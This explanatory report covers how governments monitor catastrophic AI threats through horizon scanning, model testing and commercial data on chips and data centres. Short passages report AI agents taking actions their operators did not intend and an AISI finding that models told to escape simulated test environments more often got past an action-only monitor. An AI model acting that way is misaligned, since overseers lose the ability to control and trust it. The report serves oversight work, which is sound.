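# How governments use horizon scanning and independent tests of public AI systems to track catastrophic threats

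## What a government threat-monitoring unit does

A government threat-monitoring unit is a team of officials and scientists who try to notice early when artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, and who warn the people who can act on it. A catastrophic AI threat is a way AI could cause mass death, or damage on the scale of a country or larger. It can come from misuse, such as someone using an AI system to help make a biological weapon or attack a country's computer networks. It can also come from loss of human control, when a system does serious harm that nobody asked for and people cannot stop it in time. Other parts of government mostly handle other AI harms, such as fraud, biased decisions and lost jobs.

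Governments have concrete reasons to worry about both. *Guardrails for growth* (House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) cites a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, about rogue actors' interest in AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons. On control, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in September about several cases over the summer in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) took consequential actions that their operators had not intended (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). None of these cases, which were reported by the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic and by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's own testing body, came close to a catastrophe.

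### Noticing, judging and warning

The unit first has to notice a dangerous capability or a dangerous behaviour. A capability is something a model (the trained program at the core of an AI system) can do when a person asks with enough skill, such as finding an exploitable flaw in banking software. A behaviour is something the model does without being asked while it works on something else. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance on AI incidents from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, has a definition that fits dangerous behaviour: an agent takes significant actions, without instruction from its operator or an attacker, that compromise the controls its operator set. A model can be very capable and still behave well, or behave badly but be too weak to do much harm.

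Next, the unit judges how serious the finding is. This depends on facts outside the model: who can get hold of it, how much easier it would make an attack, and whether defences already exist. The unit must then warn someone who can still act, such as a minister, a company that could hold back a release, or a hospital that needs to repair its software.

A threat-monitoring unit relies mainly on two methods to notice threats. Horizon scanning is a broad, systematic search for early signs of developments that could matter later, and it produces vague findings. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Its findings are much more precise, but they only cover questions that somebody has already thought to ask.

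Lead time is the time between a warning and when the threat becomes possible to carry out. A unit might estimate it using a test result from AISI. Narayan told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models (the most capable of their day) could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack on a national payment system takes forty hours of skilled work and current models can reliably manage five. Five hours must double three times to reach forty, so the lead time is about fifteen months. In general, the lead time is *d* × log₂(*R*/*C*), where *d* is the doubling time, *R* is the task length the attack requires and *C* is the length models can manage now.

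This estimate is crude because it assumes that task length is the attacker's only limit and that the trend will hold. Narayan added that the most recent models were substantially above the trend. If the true doubling time were three months, fifteen months of lead time would shrink to nine. The unit also can't use all of the lead time for defence. AISI published its finding in May, and the minister's statement is dated 7 September. Ministers may well have known sooner, but four months is most of a five-month doubling period. If the payment system takes a year to repair, a warning nine months ahead can limit the damage but probably can't prevent it.

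A unit can fail by giving no warning of a threat, or by giving one too late to be useful. It can also raise a false alarm by warning of a danger that was never real. False alarms can be hard to tell from correct warnings afterwards, because acting on a warning may prevent the event that would have proved it right.

The unit should issue a warning when the expected loss from staying silent is greater than the expected loss from a false alarm. Suppose a threat has probability *p* of being real, a timely warning would prevent a loss *M* if it is, and a false alarm does harm *F* through wasted effort and lost credibility. Silence then has an expected loss of *pM* and a warning has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*F*, so warning is the better choice when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). When *M* is 99 times *F*, that threshold is 1%. Because the losses in question are enormous, this favours warning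 on very thin evidence, but only up to a point. *F* can grow as false alarms accumulate, because a minister who has sat through ten of them may ignore the next warning, and a warning that nobody acts on prevents no loss.

### What the unit can observe

How much of a model a unit can examine depends on who else can use it. A public AI system is a model that outsiders can use, either through a company's service or by downloading it. A public system is open-weight if anyone can download its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, and run it on suitable hardware. This matters for safety because a company can restrict or shut down its own service, but it cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied. An unreleased model is one that its developer uses or tests but has not released to the public.

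Some models fall between these categories. One is Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which the company found highly proficient at detecting flaws in computer code. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) recounts that Anthropic and the Trump administration at first sought to restrict access to it. Selected outsiders could use a model restricted in this way, but the public could not.

A unit with no special legal powers can still use several kinds of evidence. Horizon scanners can find a new method in published research before anyone has built it into a product. Commercial data on chips, data centres and prices help the unit estimate who could train or run a powerful model and at what cost. These data don't show what the model can do, but the unit can run its own tests on public models. Evaluators outside government supply separate measurements, sometimes of models that the unit has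 not seen. Incident reports and company disclosures record what AI systems have already done, either in use by customers or in a developer's own test environment.

### Who does this work in late 2026

In the UK, this work is done mainly by the AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023. In mid-2026 it listed more than 100 technical staff, £66 million in funding a year, and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing resources. It tests leading models before and after launch. It also researches how models could be misused, such as to help with cyber attacks, and whether they can copy themselves, manipulate people or evade attempts to restrain them. In October the government announced in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to a major incident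 involving AI agents. Officials thought such an incident could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments are designed to handle.

AISI has expertise and money but no power to compel anyone. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, as of 18 November 2026 the UK had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI, and AISI was not a regulator. It relies on developers to cooperate voluntarily, which the committee pointed out does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI's assessment of a model differs from the company's. In October the government was considering whether to address this partly by using the regime around its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to have serious AI incidents and near misses identified and reported.

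The US divides the work among several bodies, and the division is new. The main civilian tester is a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency in the Department of Commerce. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the commerce secretary re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the new term covers whatever US law already defines as AI, so only the wording changed. By 16 October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and it co-wrote the guidance on AI incidents under that name. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand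 causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found in December that some agencies were still saying AI. Most of the centre's published tests carry the name CAISI.

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's remit is to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It concentrates on "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons given as examples. It also assesses foreign systems, including whether they contain backdoors or other covert malicious behaviour. The examples do not include loss of control, although the October guidance on incidents is about that risk.

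Other agencies handle classified testing. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under it, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and the security of classified networks, develops a classified benchmark with the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal systems. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. This one measures advanced cyber capabilities, and the NSA's director uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. The framework is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

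The benchmark's narrowness seems to be a serious limitation, because a model that made it far easier to design a dangerous virus but was mediocre at hacking would not cross the threshold. There is also a dispute about who should be in charge. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June 2026 guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices, noted that the order leaves NIST with only a consulting role. OpenAI and others in the industry had argued that a civilian agency should do the evaluating. Horizon thought it an open question whether CAISI would keep its place. By the autumn, CAISI at least still had the unclassified evaluations.

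A national security memorandum of 6 June 2026 made the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, the lead for deciding what intelligence to collect and analyse on other countries' AI models, applications and policies. On 4 October Trump gave the director, Jay Clayton, a second job as head of a new Super Intelligence Force. According to the Associated Press report in Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and it answers to Trump and the White House chief of staff. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). The group's announced purpose is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America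 ahead in AI and to protect the interests of Americans. That purpose is much broader than watching for threats, and its two aims could easily conflict when a warning concerns an American product.

No single American body appears to be responsible for all of this work. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* argues that the government has too little capacity to handle extreme threats from frontier AI, and proposes a much larger CAISI with its own high-security computing facilities.

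The corresponding body in the European Union is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Unlike AISI and CAISI, it is backed by a law, the EU's AI Act, which lets the Commission demand information from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate those models itself.

### Why use public evidence at all

For a unit without such powers, the most obvious advantage of public evidence is that gathering it doesn't require a developer's permission. Officials can download an open-weight model, or pay for a service as any customer would. The company can complain about the results, but it can't veto the test. Relying on a developer's agreement puts the unit in a weaker position, because the developer can withhold access and the unit may hesitate to publish something that would damage the relationship.

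Public evidence is also easier to verify. When a unit publishes a result on an open-weight model, a university can check the result by running the same test on the same parameters, which nobody outside government can do with the NSA's classified benchmark. A responsible unit will not publish the details of a test that amounts to instructions for a weapon, but outsiders can still examine the method and the scoring. A sceptical minister will find it harder to dismiss a warning that independent scientists have confirmed.

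Most of the leading AI developers are American or Chinese and so outside British jurisdiction, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observed. Chinese firms are unlikely to invite Western intelligence agencies to test their systems before release, but they publish a growing number of open-weight models. NIST lists evaluations of several, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June. Testing such models after release may be the only way a Western government can measure them directly.

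The main argument against relying on public evidence is that the strongest models may not be public. For example, by Horizon's account, Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks on the day Anthropic announced Mythos, and described its capabilities as a "step function change". A unit that tested only publicly available models that day would have measured weaker systems and underestimated the danger. Testing agreements with developers exist largely to close this gap.

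How much the objection matters depends on the threat. Most attackers can only misuse models they can obtain, so public models are roughly the right ones to test for misuse, and an unreleased model mainly shows what attackers will have later. They may not have to wait long. Klare notes that experts soon recognised that other companies, some of them Chinese, had or would shortly have capabilities similar to those of Mythos. The objection is stronger for loss of control, because a company can lose control of a model internally before releasing it, and no test of public systems would catch that as it happened.

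## Horizon scanning and published research

Researchers often publish the ideas behind a new AI capability months or years before anyone sells it. Horizon scanners read this work for early, ambiguous signs of a possible development, called weak signals. *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* (2026) contrasts this with evidence synthesis, in which reviewers combine finished studies to reach a reliable conclusion. A scan comes earlier, when there are too few studies to combine, so it produces a list of things to investigate rather than findings.

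### How a scan works

A team starts by setting a question narrow enough that two scanners who find the same paper can probably agree on whether it belongs. A threat-monitoring unit might ask which published methods could, within two years, let a model that anyone can download carry out a cyber attack without expert help. "What is new in AI?" is too broad, because almost every paper would count as an answer.

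Next, the team collects signals. Journal and conference papers have passed review, which makes them slow to appear. Preprints, which researchers post online before review, appear sooner but are less reliable. Patents are slower than papers, since patent offices generally publish applications 18 months after filing, but they show what a company thinks is worth protecting. Code can reveal a release in advance. In March 2025, for example, Alibaba's engineers added support for its Qwen3 models to a public software library about a month before the models came out. Developers' technical reports, which describe how a company built and tested a model, are often the most informative source, but the company chooses what goes in them.

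The team then filters what it has collected by merging duplicates and discarding whatever doesn't fit the question. Horizon scanners in medicine have done this for years. *PD156 Scanning The Right Horizons* (Ng, Ju and colleagues, 2025) reports that Singapore's scanners identified 1,703 medical technologies between 2020 and 2023. *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning* (Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) describes a Spanish national programme that searches medical papers and the biomedical press. A working group and clinicians screen the results, and the remaining technologies are ranked with a scoring tool.

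Many scans use a version of the Delphi method to score the remaining items. Experts judge each item separately, learn what the rest of the group thought, and then judge it again. Keeping the scores confidential makes it easier for a junior participant to disagree with a famous one. *A horizon scan of emerging issues for global conservation in 2019*, by Sutherland, Broad and colleagues, describes the procedure in enough detail to copy. The 28 participants consulted about 495 people and collected 91 issues. Each participant scored every issue from 0 to 1,000 for its novelty and the size of its possible effects. The organisers varied the order of the list, because people may tire and score later items differently. They then turned each person's scores into ranks, so that someone who gave high marks to everything had no more influence than anyone else.

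The 35 issues with the best median ranks went through to the next round. Participants could also bring back an issue they thought the others had undervalued, and they brought back one. Another had since emerged in the news, bringing the total to 37. At least two people investigated each issue before the group met in Cambridge in September 2018. After discussing an issue, everyone scored it again confidentially, and the 15 with the best median ranks became the published list.

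A threat-monitoring unit could copy most of this, but I would expect trouble from the scoring.

Novel issues score higher, so a well-known danger could drop off the list just as it becomes urgent. Sutherland and colleagues partly address this by admitting well-known issues whose intensity has changed markedly. The median also hides minority views. If five virologists rank an issue first and the other 23 participants rank it sixtieth, its median rank is sixtieth and it is dropped, even though the virologists may be the only people who understood it. The right to rescue an issue therefore matters more to a unit looking for rare disasters than to a group choosing 15 interesting topics.

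Finally, the team writes up each surviving issue. A good entry gives the evidence and its date, what would still have to happen for the threat to become real, and whom to warn. It should also name something that would show the concern to be mistaken, so that others can assess it later. Scanners have no shared standard for these entries. *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* notes that they also lack standard guidance on reporting how they identify, select and prioritise items, which makes scans hard to compare.

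### Automated scanning

Experts can only score developments that someone has already found, and nobody can read all published research. Software can track how much is being published, usually by grouping papers that cite each other into clusters and identifying the clusters that are growing unusually fast.

The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, funded the best-known attempt from 2011 to 2017. According to IARPA's *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE)*, the programme rested on the hypothesis that emerging technologies leave discernible traces in papers and patents. The main contractors, Columbia University, Raytheon BBN and SRI International, had to build systems that could read this literature in English and Chinese, pick out emerging technical terms, and give an analyst the evidence for each choice.

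It proved difficult to measure whether the choices were any good. Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020), in *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research*, recount that the programme tried comparing them with expert opinion and with how often people used the terms later. It eventually borrowed a standard from weather forecasting. When forecasters predict a major storm three days ahead, they are right about one time in three, and they miss about half of the storms that occur. The critical success index combines both kinds of error:

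critical success index = hits / (hits + false alarms + misses)

A forecaster with one hit, two false alarms and one miss scores 1/4, or 25%, which became the threshold for forecasting research growth three years ahead. Klavans and colleagues report the threshold but not the FUSE teams' scores, so the best published figures are for Klavans and colleagues' own later method.

That method divides tens of millions of papers into about 92,000 research communities, each a cluster of papers on a common problem. A community grows exceptionally if its share of the world's papers rises by more than 8% a year, which corresponds to about 10% a year in the number of papers. The calculation starts from the community's earlier peak, so one that is recovering from a dip has to make up the lost ground first. To forecast growth, the software computes a score for each community:

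score = 0.292 × *stage* + 0.473 × *youth* + 0.100 × *shift* + 0.113 × *prestige*

*Stage* is high if the community's share of papers is at its peak now, and *youth* is high if most of its papers are recent. *Shift* measures whether the community's authors cite newer work than they used to, and *prestige* counts its papers in the top 250 journals. The software puts all four on a common scale and adds them up, and the highest-scoring communities become the forecasts.

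The method worked well for computing. Of the 3,261 computing communities with at least 20 papers in 2014, 172 went on to grow exceptionally. The method identified 65% of these, and 43% of its forecasts were right, compared with about 5% if communities had been chosen at random. Its critical success index was about 35%. It met the FUSE standard in six of the nine broad fields of science.

These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance, because the researchers set the number of forecasts at one and a half times the number of communities that actually grew, which nobody can know in advance. The restriction to communities with at least 20 papers is a more serious problem for threat monitoring. When the researchers included smaller ones, the overall index did not reach 25% in any year. A weak signal is often only a handful of papers, so the method is least reliable for the small communities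 that a threat-monitoring unit would most like to track.

Its 2018 forecasts show the difficulty. Generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks compete and one learns to produce realistic images, came first on the list for AI applications. They were a sensible choice, but the technique was four years old and its research community had already published 964 papers that year. None of the top ten labels mentions the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers had published in 2017. Some transformer papers may have been in a cluster with another name, such as "word embedding", but an analyst reading the list would not have known.

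Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) maintains a public map of about 87,000 such clusters. In *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends*, Probasco and Schoeberl (2024) tested whether the map could help the US Department of Defense. From the 34,387 clusters that contained papers by authors connected to the department, they kept the 17 in which those papers were influential, other fields were citing the work heavily, and at least half of all papers in the cluster concerned AI. They showed these to six experts, who were most surprised by a fast-growing cluster on forging images and detecting forgeries, which they thought could matter for disinformation and clandestine operations.

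The list included nothing about large language models, even though ChatGPT had been released two years earlier. Probasco and Schoeberl attribute this to the lag between a discovery and the papers about it. CSET also redraws its clusters only every two years, so very new research can end up in an older cluster. The experts noticed the gap, which is a good reason to have people review the software's output. The exercise was a proof of concept and produced no accuracy rate. Participants with the largest personal networks, which they had built for horizon scanning, found it least useful.

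### How well past scans predicted

A government that spends money because of a horizon scan needs to know how often the developments on it actually happen, even though a scan can help officials prepare for several possibilities without saying which will occur. Some people who do horizon scanning would object to being graded on predictions. The first commandment in the UK Government's *The ten commandments of horizon scanning* (2018) is not to think that scanning is about predicting the future.

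Simpson, Hyde and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting*, checked this for the UK's main early-warning system for medical technology. They treated each prediction like a diagnostic test and compared it with experts' opinions of the technology's impact three to five years later. The system had flagged 71% of the technologies that turned out to matter and correctly passed over 73% of those that didn't. Yet only 14% of the technologies it flagged went on to matter. The published percentages and margins of error fit a sample of about 122 technologies, divided roughly like this:

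| | Large impact | No large impact |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5 | 31 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 84 |

False alarms were common because important technologies were rare. Even a fairly accurate test will mostly flag harmless cases when only 6% of cases are real, and the proportion of real cases is probably even lower for catastrophic threats. A 14% success rate may still be good enough, because catastrophic losses can justify a warning at a probability as low as 1%. The 71% figure is very uncertain because it rests on very few important technologies, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 92%.

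The conservation scanners seem to have done better. Their first global scan, in 2009, listed 15 topics, which Sutherland and colleagues reviewed in *Ten Years On* (2019). Judging by scientific papers and news coverage, five topics had had widespread effects, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat. Six had had moderate effects, one had had a small effect, and three had not emerged. On a generous count, 11 of the 15 were hits. However, the organisers were assessing their own work, and publishing the list may itself have generated some of the later papers and news. Their enthusiasm shows in The Applied Ecologist's Blog's *Conservation issues on the horizon* (2019), which repeats a suggestion that the scans could be their funder's most effective grant ever.

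We can't learn what the scan missed from the 11 hits or the enthusiasm. Hits are easy to count because the scanners wrote them down. To count the misses, someone would have to list everything that became important to conservation over the decade and check it against the 2009 scan, and people would disagree about what belonged on that list. Simpson and colleagues could count some misses, but apparently only among technologies the system had already assessed, so a technology it never found would not appear in the table.

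Ng and colleagues tried an easier check by comparing the technologies that Singapore had assessed in depth with a Canadian agency's ten leading trends. A trend that appears only on the Canadian list may be one that Singapore missed, but two agencies that read the same journals can easily overlook the same thing. A threat-monitoring unit could also keep its rejected items and review them after a few years, which would at least show whether the experts were right to reject them. For the 2019 conservation scan, that would mean following up the 77 issues that didn't make the final 15.

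Warnings can also change the outcomes they predict. Simpson and colleagues note that the medical scanning system existed partly to control the spread of new technologies, so it may have reduced the impact of some that it flagged. In conservation, a warning could do the opposite by attracting attention that then counts as evidence that the issue was important. Warnings about AI threats could have either effect.

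### Grading the UK's 2023 scan of frontier AI

The UK Government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* is a good test of horizon scanning because it made specific statements about the future, some of which can now be checked. The Government Office for Science wrote it between April and September 2023 with help from more than 50 experts, and published it that October. Three years later, its predictions about which developments would matter have held up well, but its predictions about their timing have been weak.

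The paper was half right about who would build the leading models. It named OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, and expected a few other companies to join them within 18 months, possibly including Amazon and Apple. Amazon launched its Nova models within that period, in December 2024. Apple released language models for its own devices, but none at the frontier. The forecast did not mention the more important entrants, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek, although both already existed when the paper came out. One of the paper's five scenarios for 2030 did, however, include authoritarian states releasing some of the most advanced models.

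Most of the experts doubted that open-source models would catch up with the leading companies. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were still behind the best public ones, but only by months. They were Chinese, whereas the paper had pointed to Meta as the company with the resources to compete. The experts' statement was correct, but a minister who concluded from it that dangerous capabilities would stay with a few American companies would have been badly misled.

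The paper also cited an estimate that demand for high-quality training text would exceed supply by 2026, and warned that this could hamper progress. Progress did not slow, whether or not the text ran short. METR, an independent evaluator, examined OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) reports that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025.

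The paper was right about efficiency but too cautious. It treated methods that deliver similar performance with much less computing power as a possible complication, since they could change who was able to compete. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities.

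Several of the paper's statements are too vague to grade. The paper said that agents able to do more than basic tasks would require "substantial research", which was true but set no date. By late 2026 models were often completing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The experts' estimates of when artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people at most mental work, would arrive ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never, so almost no outcome could have contradicted them. The paper also reported that some expected models to solve more complex mathematics. They do, but a reader in 2023, when models could still fail at very simple problems, would hardly have guessed how quickly they would improve. In *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the revised top tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark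 of very difficult mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% when that tier launched in July 2025.

The most useful part is probably the list of capabilities that could make a model dangerous, which included acting autonomously, evading human oversight, behaving differently in training than in use, and self-improvement. Governments and developers now test for all of these. For instance, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that recent models instructed to escape weak simulated test environments more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. A unit that had used the 2023 list to decide what to measure would have chosen well, but it would not have known how soon these capabilities would appear.

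### What DeepSeek had published before R1

On 27 January 2025 the chip designer Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. A week earlier DeepSeek had released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on difficult mathematics, and anyone could download it. It was not a catastrophic threat, but one company no longer controlled the capability, and nobody could recall the model once it was released. Governments and investors were surprised, although DeepSeek had spent almost a year publishing the research behind R1.

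The first was a training method called group relative policy optimisation, which the company's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (February 2024). It is a form of reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding good answers. It takes less computing power than the standard method, which needed a second model to estimate how good an answer was likely to be. DeepSeek's method instead has the model answer the same question several times and compares the answers. Each answer gets a value of (*r* − *m*)/*s*, where *r* is its reward, *m* is the group's average reward and *s* is the standard deviation. Suppose a model gives eight answers and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The correct answers get a value of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, and training then makes reasoning like that in the correct answers more likely. On a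 small model with 7 billion parameters, the method raised the score on a test of competition mathematics from 46.8% to 51.7%.

The company then showed that it could build large models cheaply. *DeepSeek-V2* (May 2024) described a model with 236 billion parameters that used only 21 billion of them for each piece of text it processed. DeepSeek reported that the model cost 42.5% less to train than its earlier model, which had 67 billion parameters. In August, *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* described the computing cluster that the company and its parent had built from 10,000 Nvidia chips.

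The next clue came in September 2024, when OpenAI launched o1-preview and said that the model's accuracy improved with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. OpenAI did not explain how the training worked, but competitors now knew that the general approach was worth pursuing.

On 20 November DeepSeek put a preview called R1-Lite on its chat service. The company said the model matched o1-preview on two mathematics benchmarks and promised that open models would follow. On 26 December it released V3, a general model with 671 billion parameters. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* put the cost of the final training run at $5.576 million, excluding earlier experiments, a figure that later did much to alarm investors. The report, published more than three weeks before R1's release, also disclosed that DeepSeek had used one of its R1 models to improve V3's reasoning.

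Analysts running a scan at the end of December would still have had to make some inferences. The biggest was that a training method demonstrated on a 7-billion-parameter model would work on one almost a hundred times larger. *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) first reported that reinforcement learning alone had raised the score of V3's base model from 15.6% to 71% on a difficult mathematics competition. Analysts would also have had to trust DeepSeek's promise to release the model, which was reasonable because the company had released its previous main models.

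By late November, a careful scanner could have written that a downloadable Chinese model about as good as o1-preview was likely within months, which would have given a government about two months' warning. The forecast need not have relied on DeepSeek, because Alibaba released its own downloadable reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, on 28 November. The fall in Nvidia's shares was much harder to foresee. The $5.576 million figure had been public for a month by then, so the surprise was how investors interpreted it.

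The right papers are easy to find in hindsight. A scanner in 2024 would have seen similar announcements from many companies, some of which came to nothing, and a fair test would count those false alarms too. The scanning method also matters. Software that looks for growing clusters would almost certainly have missed R1. Klavans and colleagues consider their method best suited to forecasts three or four years ahead and unsuitable for less than two, because papers take time to appear. The sequence from *DeepSeekMath* to R1 took less than one year. Someone who regularly read technical reports from a short list of developers would have done much better.

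### What the literature leaves out

DeepSeek was unusually open. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute or data, citing competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun holding back generative AI papers for six months if it considered them strategic. A scan of published research will therefore tend to show more about companies that publish freely than about those furthest ahead. Probasco and Schoeberl also note that restrictions on Chinese databases leave Chinese-language research underrepresented in CSET's data.

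A halt in publication can also be a warning sign. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. A threat-monitoring unit could similarly record which research groups have stopped publishing on a subject. Such a halt is weaker evidence now than it was in wartime, because AI companies have commercial reasons to keep their methods secret.

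Some published research is wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), found 294 papers across 17 fields affected by leakage, in which information from the test data gets into training and makes a model look better than it is. The UK Government's 2023 paper raised a similar concern about language models, whose training data may include the test questions. It also described a claim from an unverified blog that AutoGPT, an early agent, had built an app by itself. Other users found that the agent frequently got stuck in a loop. Horizon scanners can avoid passing on some false alarms by waiting for others to repeat a result, but they then give less warning of real threats. If the developer has released the model or the code, the scanning unit can shorten the wait by running the test itself.

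Research papers are multiplying too quickly for people to read them all. The preprint server arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, roughly double the monthly number two years earlier, according to its paper *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). These cover physics, mathematics and other subjects as well as AI. Reading every abstract at one minute each would take more than 670 hours a month, which is full-time work for at least four people. On 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its moderators had been seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope", and it described the cap as a stopgap response to AI.

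A preprint server's author cap did not reduce total submissions. Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) that submissions reached 42,152 in October, a record at the time. At that volume, a horizon-scanning unit will probably have to let language models do the first reading. People should then check a random sample of the papers the models discard, because any threat the models missed will be among them.

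## Chips, data centres, prices and other commercial data

AI companies can keep their research secret, but they have to buy chips, find electricity to run them and sell to customers. Shareholders, planning officials and customers each see part of this. A threat-monitoring unit can use their records to estimate who can build a powerful model and who can afford to use one. The research organisation Epoch AI has already done much of the groundwork, and publishes free datasets on chips, data centres and models, usually with its methods and error ranges.

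### Counting chips

Chip companies rarely reveal exactly how many AI chips they sell. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales divides the revenue each company reports to investors among its types of chip, then divides each type's revenue by its price to estimate the number sold. In an invented example, if one type of chip brought in $9 billion in a quarter, customers bought 300,000 of them at $30,000 each, or 360,000 at $25,000 each. Large customers negotiate their prices privately, so uncertainty about prices is hard to remove, and Epoch AI gives 90% confidence intervals where it can.

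Analysts convert chips of different designs into H100-equivalents so that they can add them up. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that can perform at most 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world total at around 20 million H100-equivalents in May. A large training run might occupy 100,000 of them for three months, or half of one per cent of the total. The global total helps analysts see how fast the industry is growing, but it is too coarse to reveal a single dangerous training run.

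Sales figures also show only who first bought a chip. According to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At about $30,000 each, that would be 100,000 chips, enough for all of that training run.

### Finding data centres

Large numbers of chips have to be housed in data centres, which are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres describes how its analysts find them through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. Free satellite images are too blurred to show equipment, but they show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs. In sharper commercial images, analysts look for large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electricity substation, a combination that ordinary warehouses don't have.

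The cooling units are the most informative, because nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat. Analysts count the units and their fans and estimate how much heat each unit can remove. They then calculate the power available to the computing equipment (IT power):

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, and used their model to estimate a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow given in a permit document implied almost exactly the same figure.

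Epoch AI estimates the IT power of data centres using a method that involves counting fans in satellite images. It thinks its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time, although its analysts tuned the model partly on the data they checked it against. The analysts can also misidentify equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they first mistook one kind of cooling unit for another and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

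Permits help to catch such errors. American developers normally need an air-quality permit for a data centre's diesel generators, and the application may list every generator and include blueprints. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of the power for each building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

A unit can use that figure to estimate the number of chips. The default allowance for cooling and other overheads at companies other than the largest cloud providers is a factor of 1.4, so dividing 147 megawatts by 1.4 leaves 105 megawatts for computing equipment. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that each of Nvidia's GB200 chips uses about 2,090 watts, including its share of the surrounding equipment. If it used only GB200s, the building would hold about 50,000 of them, equivalent to about 127,000 H100s.

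Even the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A unit that spots the land clearing could have more than a year's notice that somebody will have a lot of computing power. It may not learn who, because AI companies rent much of their capacity and the contracts are often secret.

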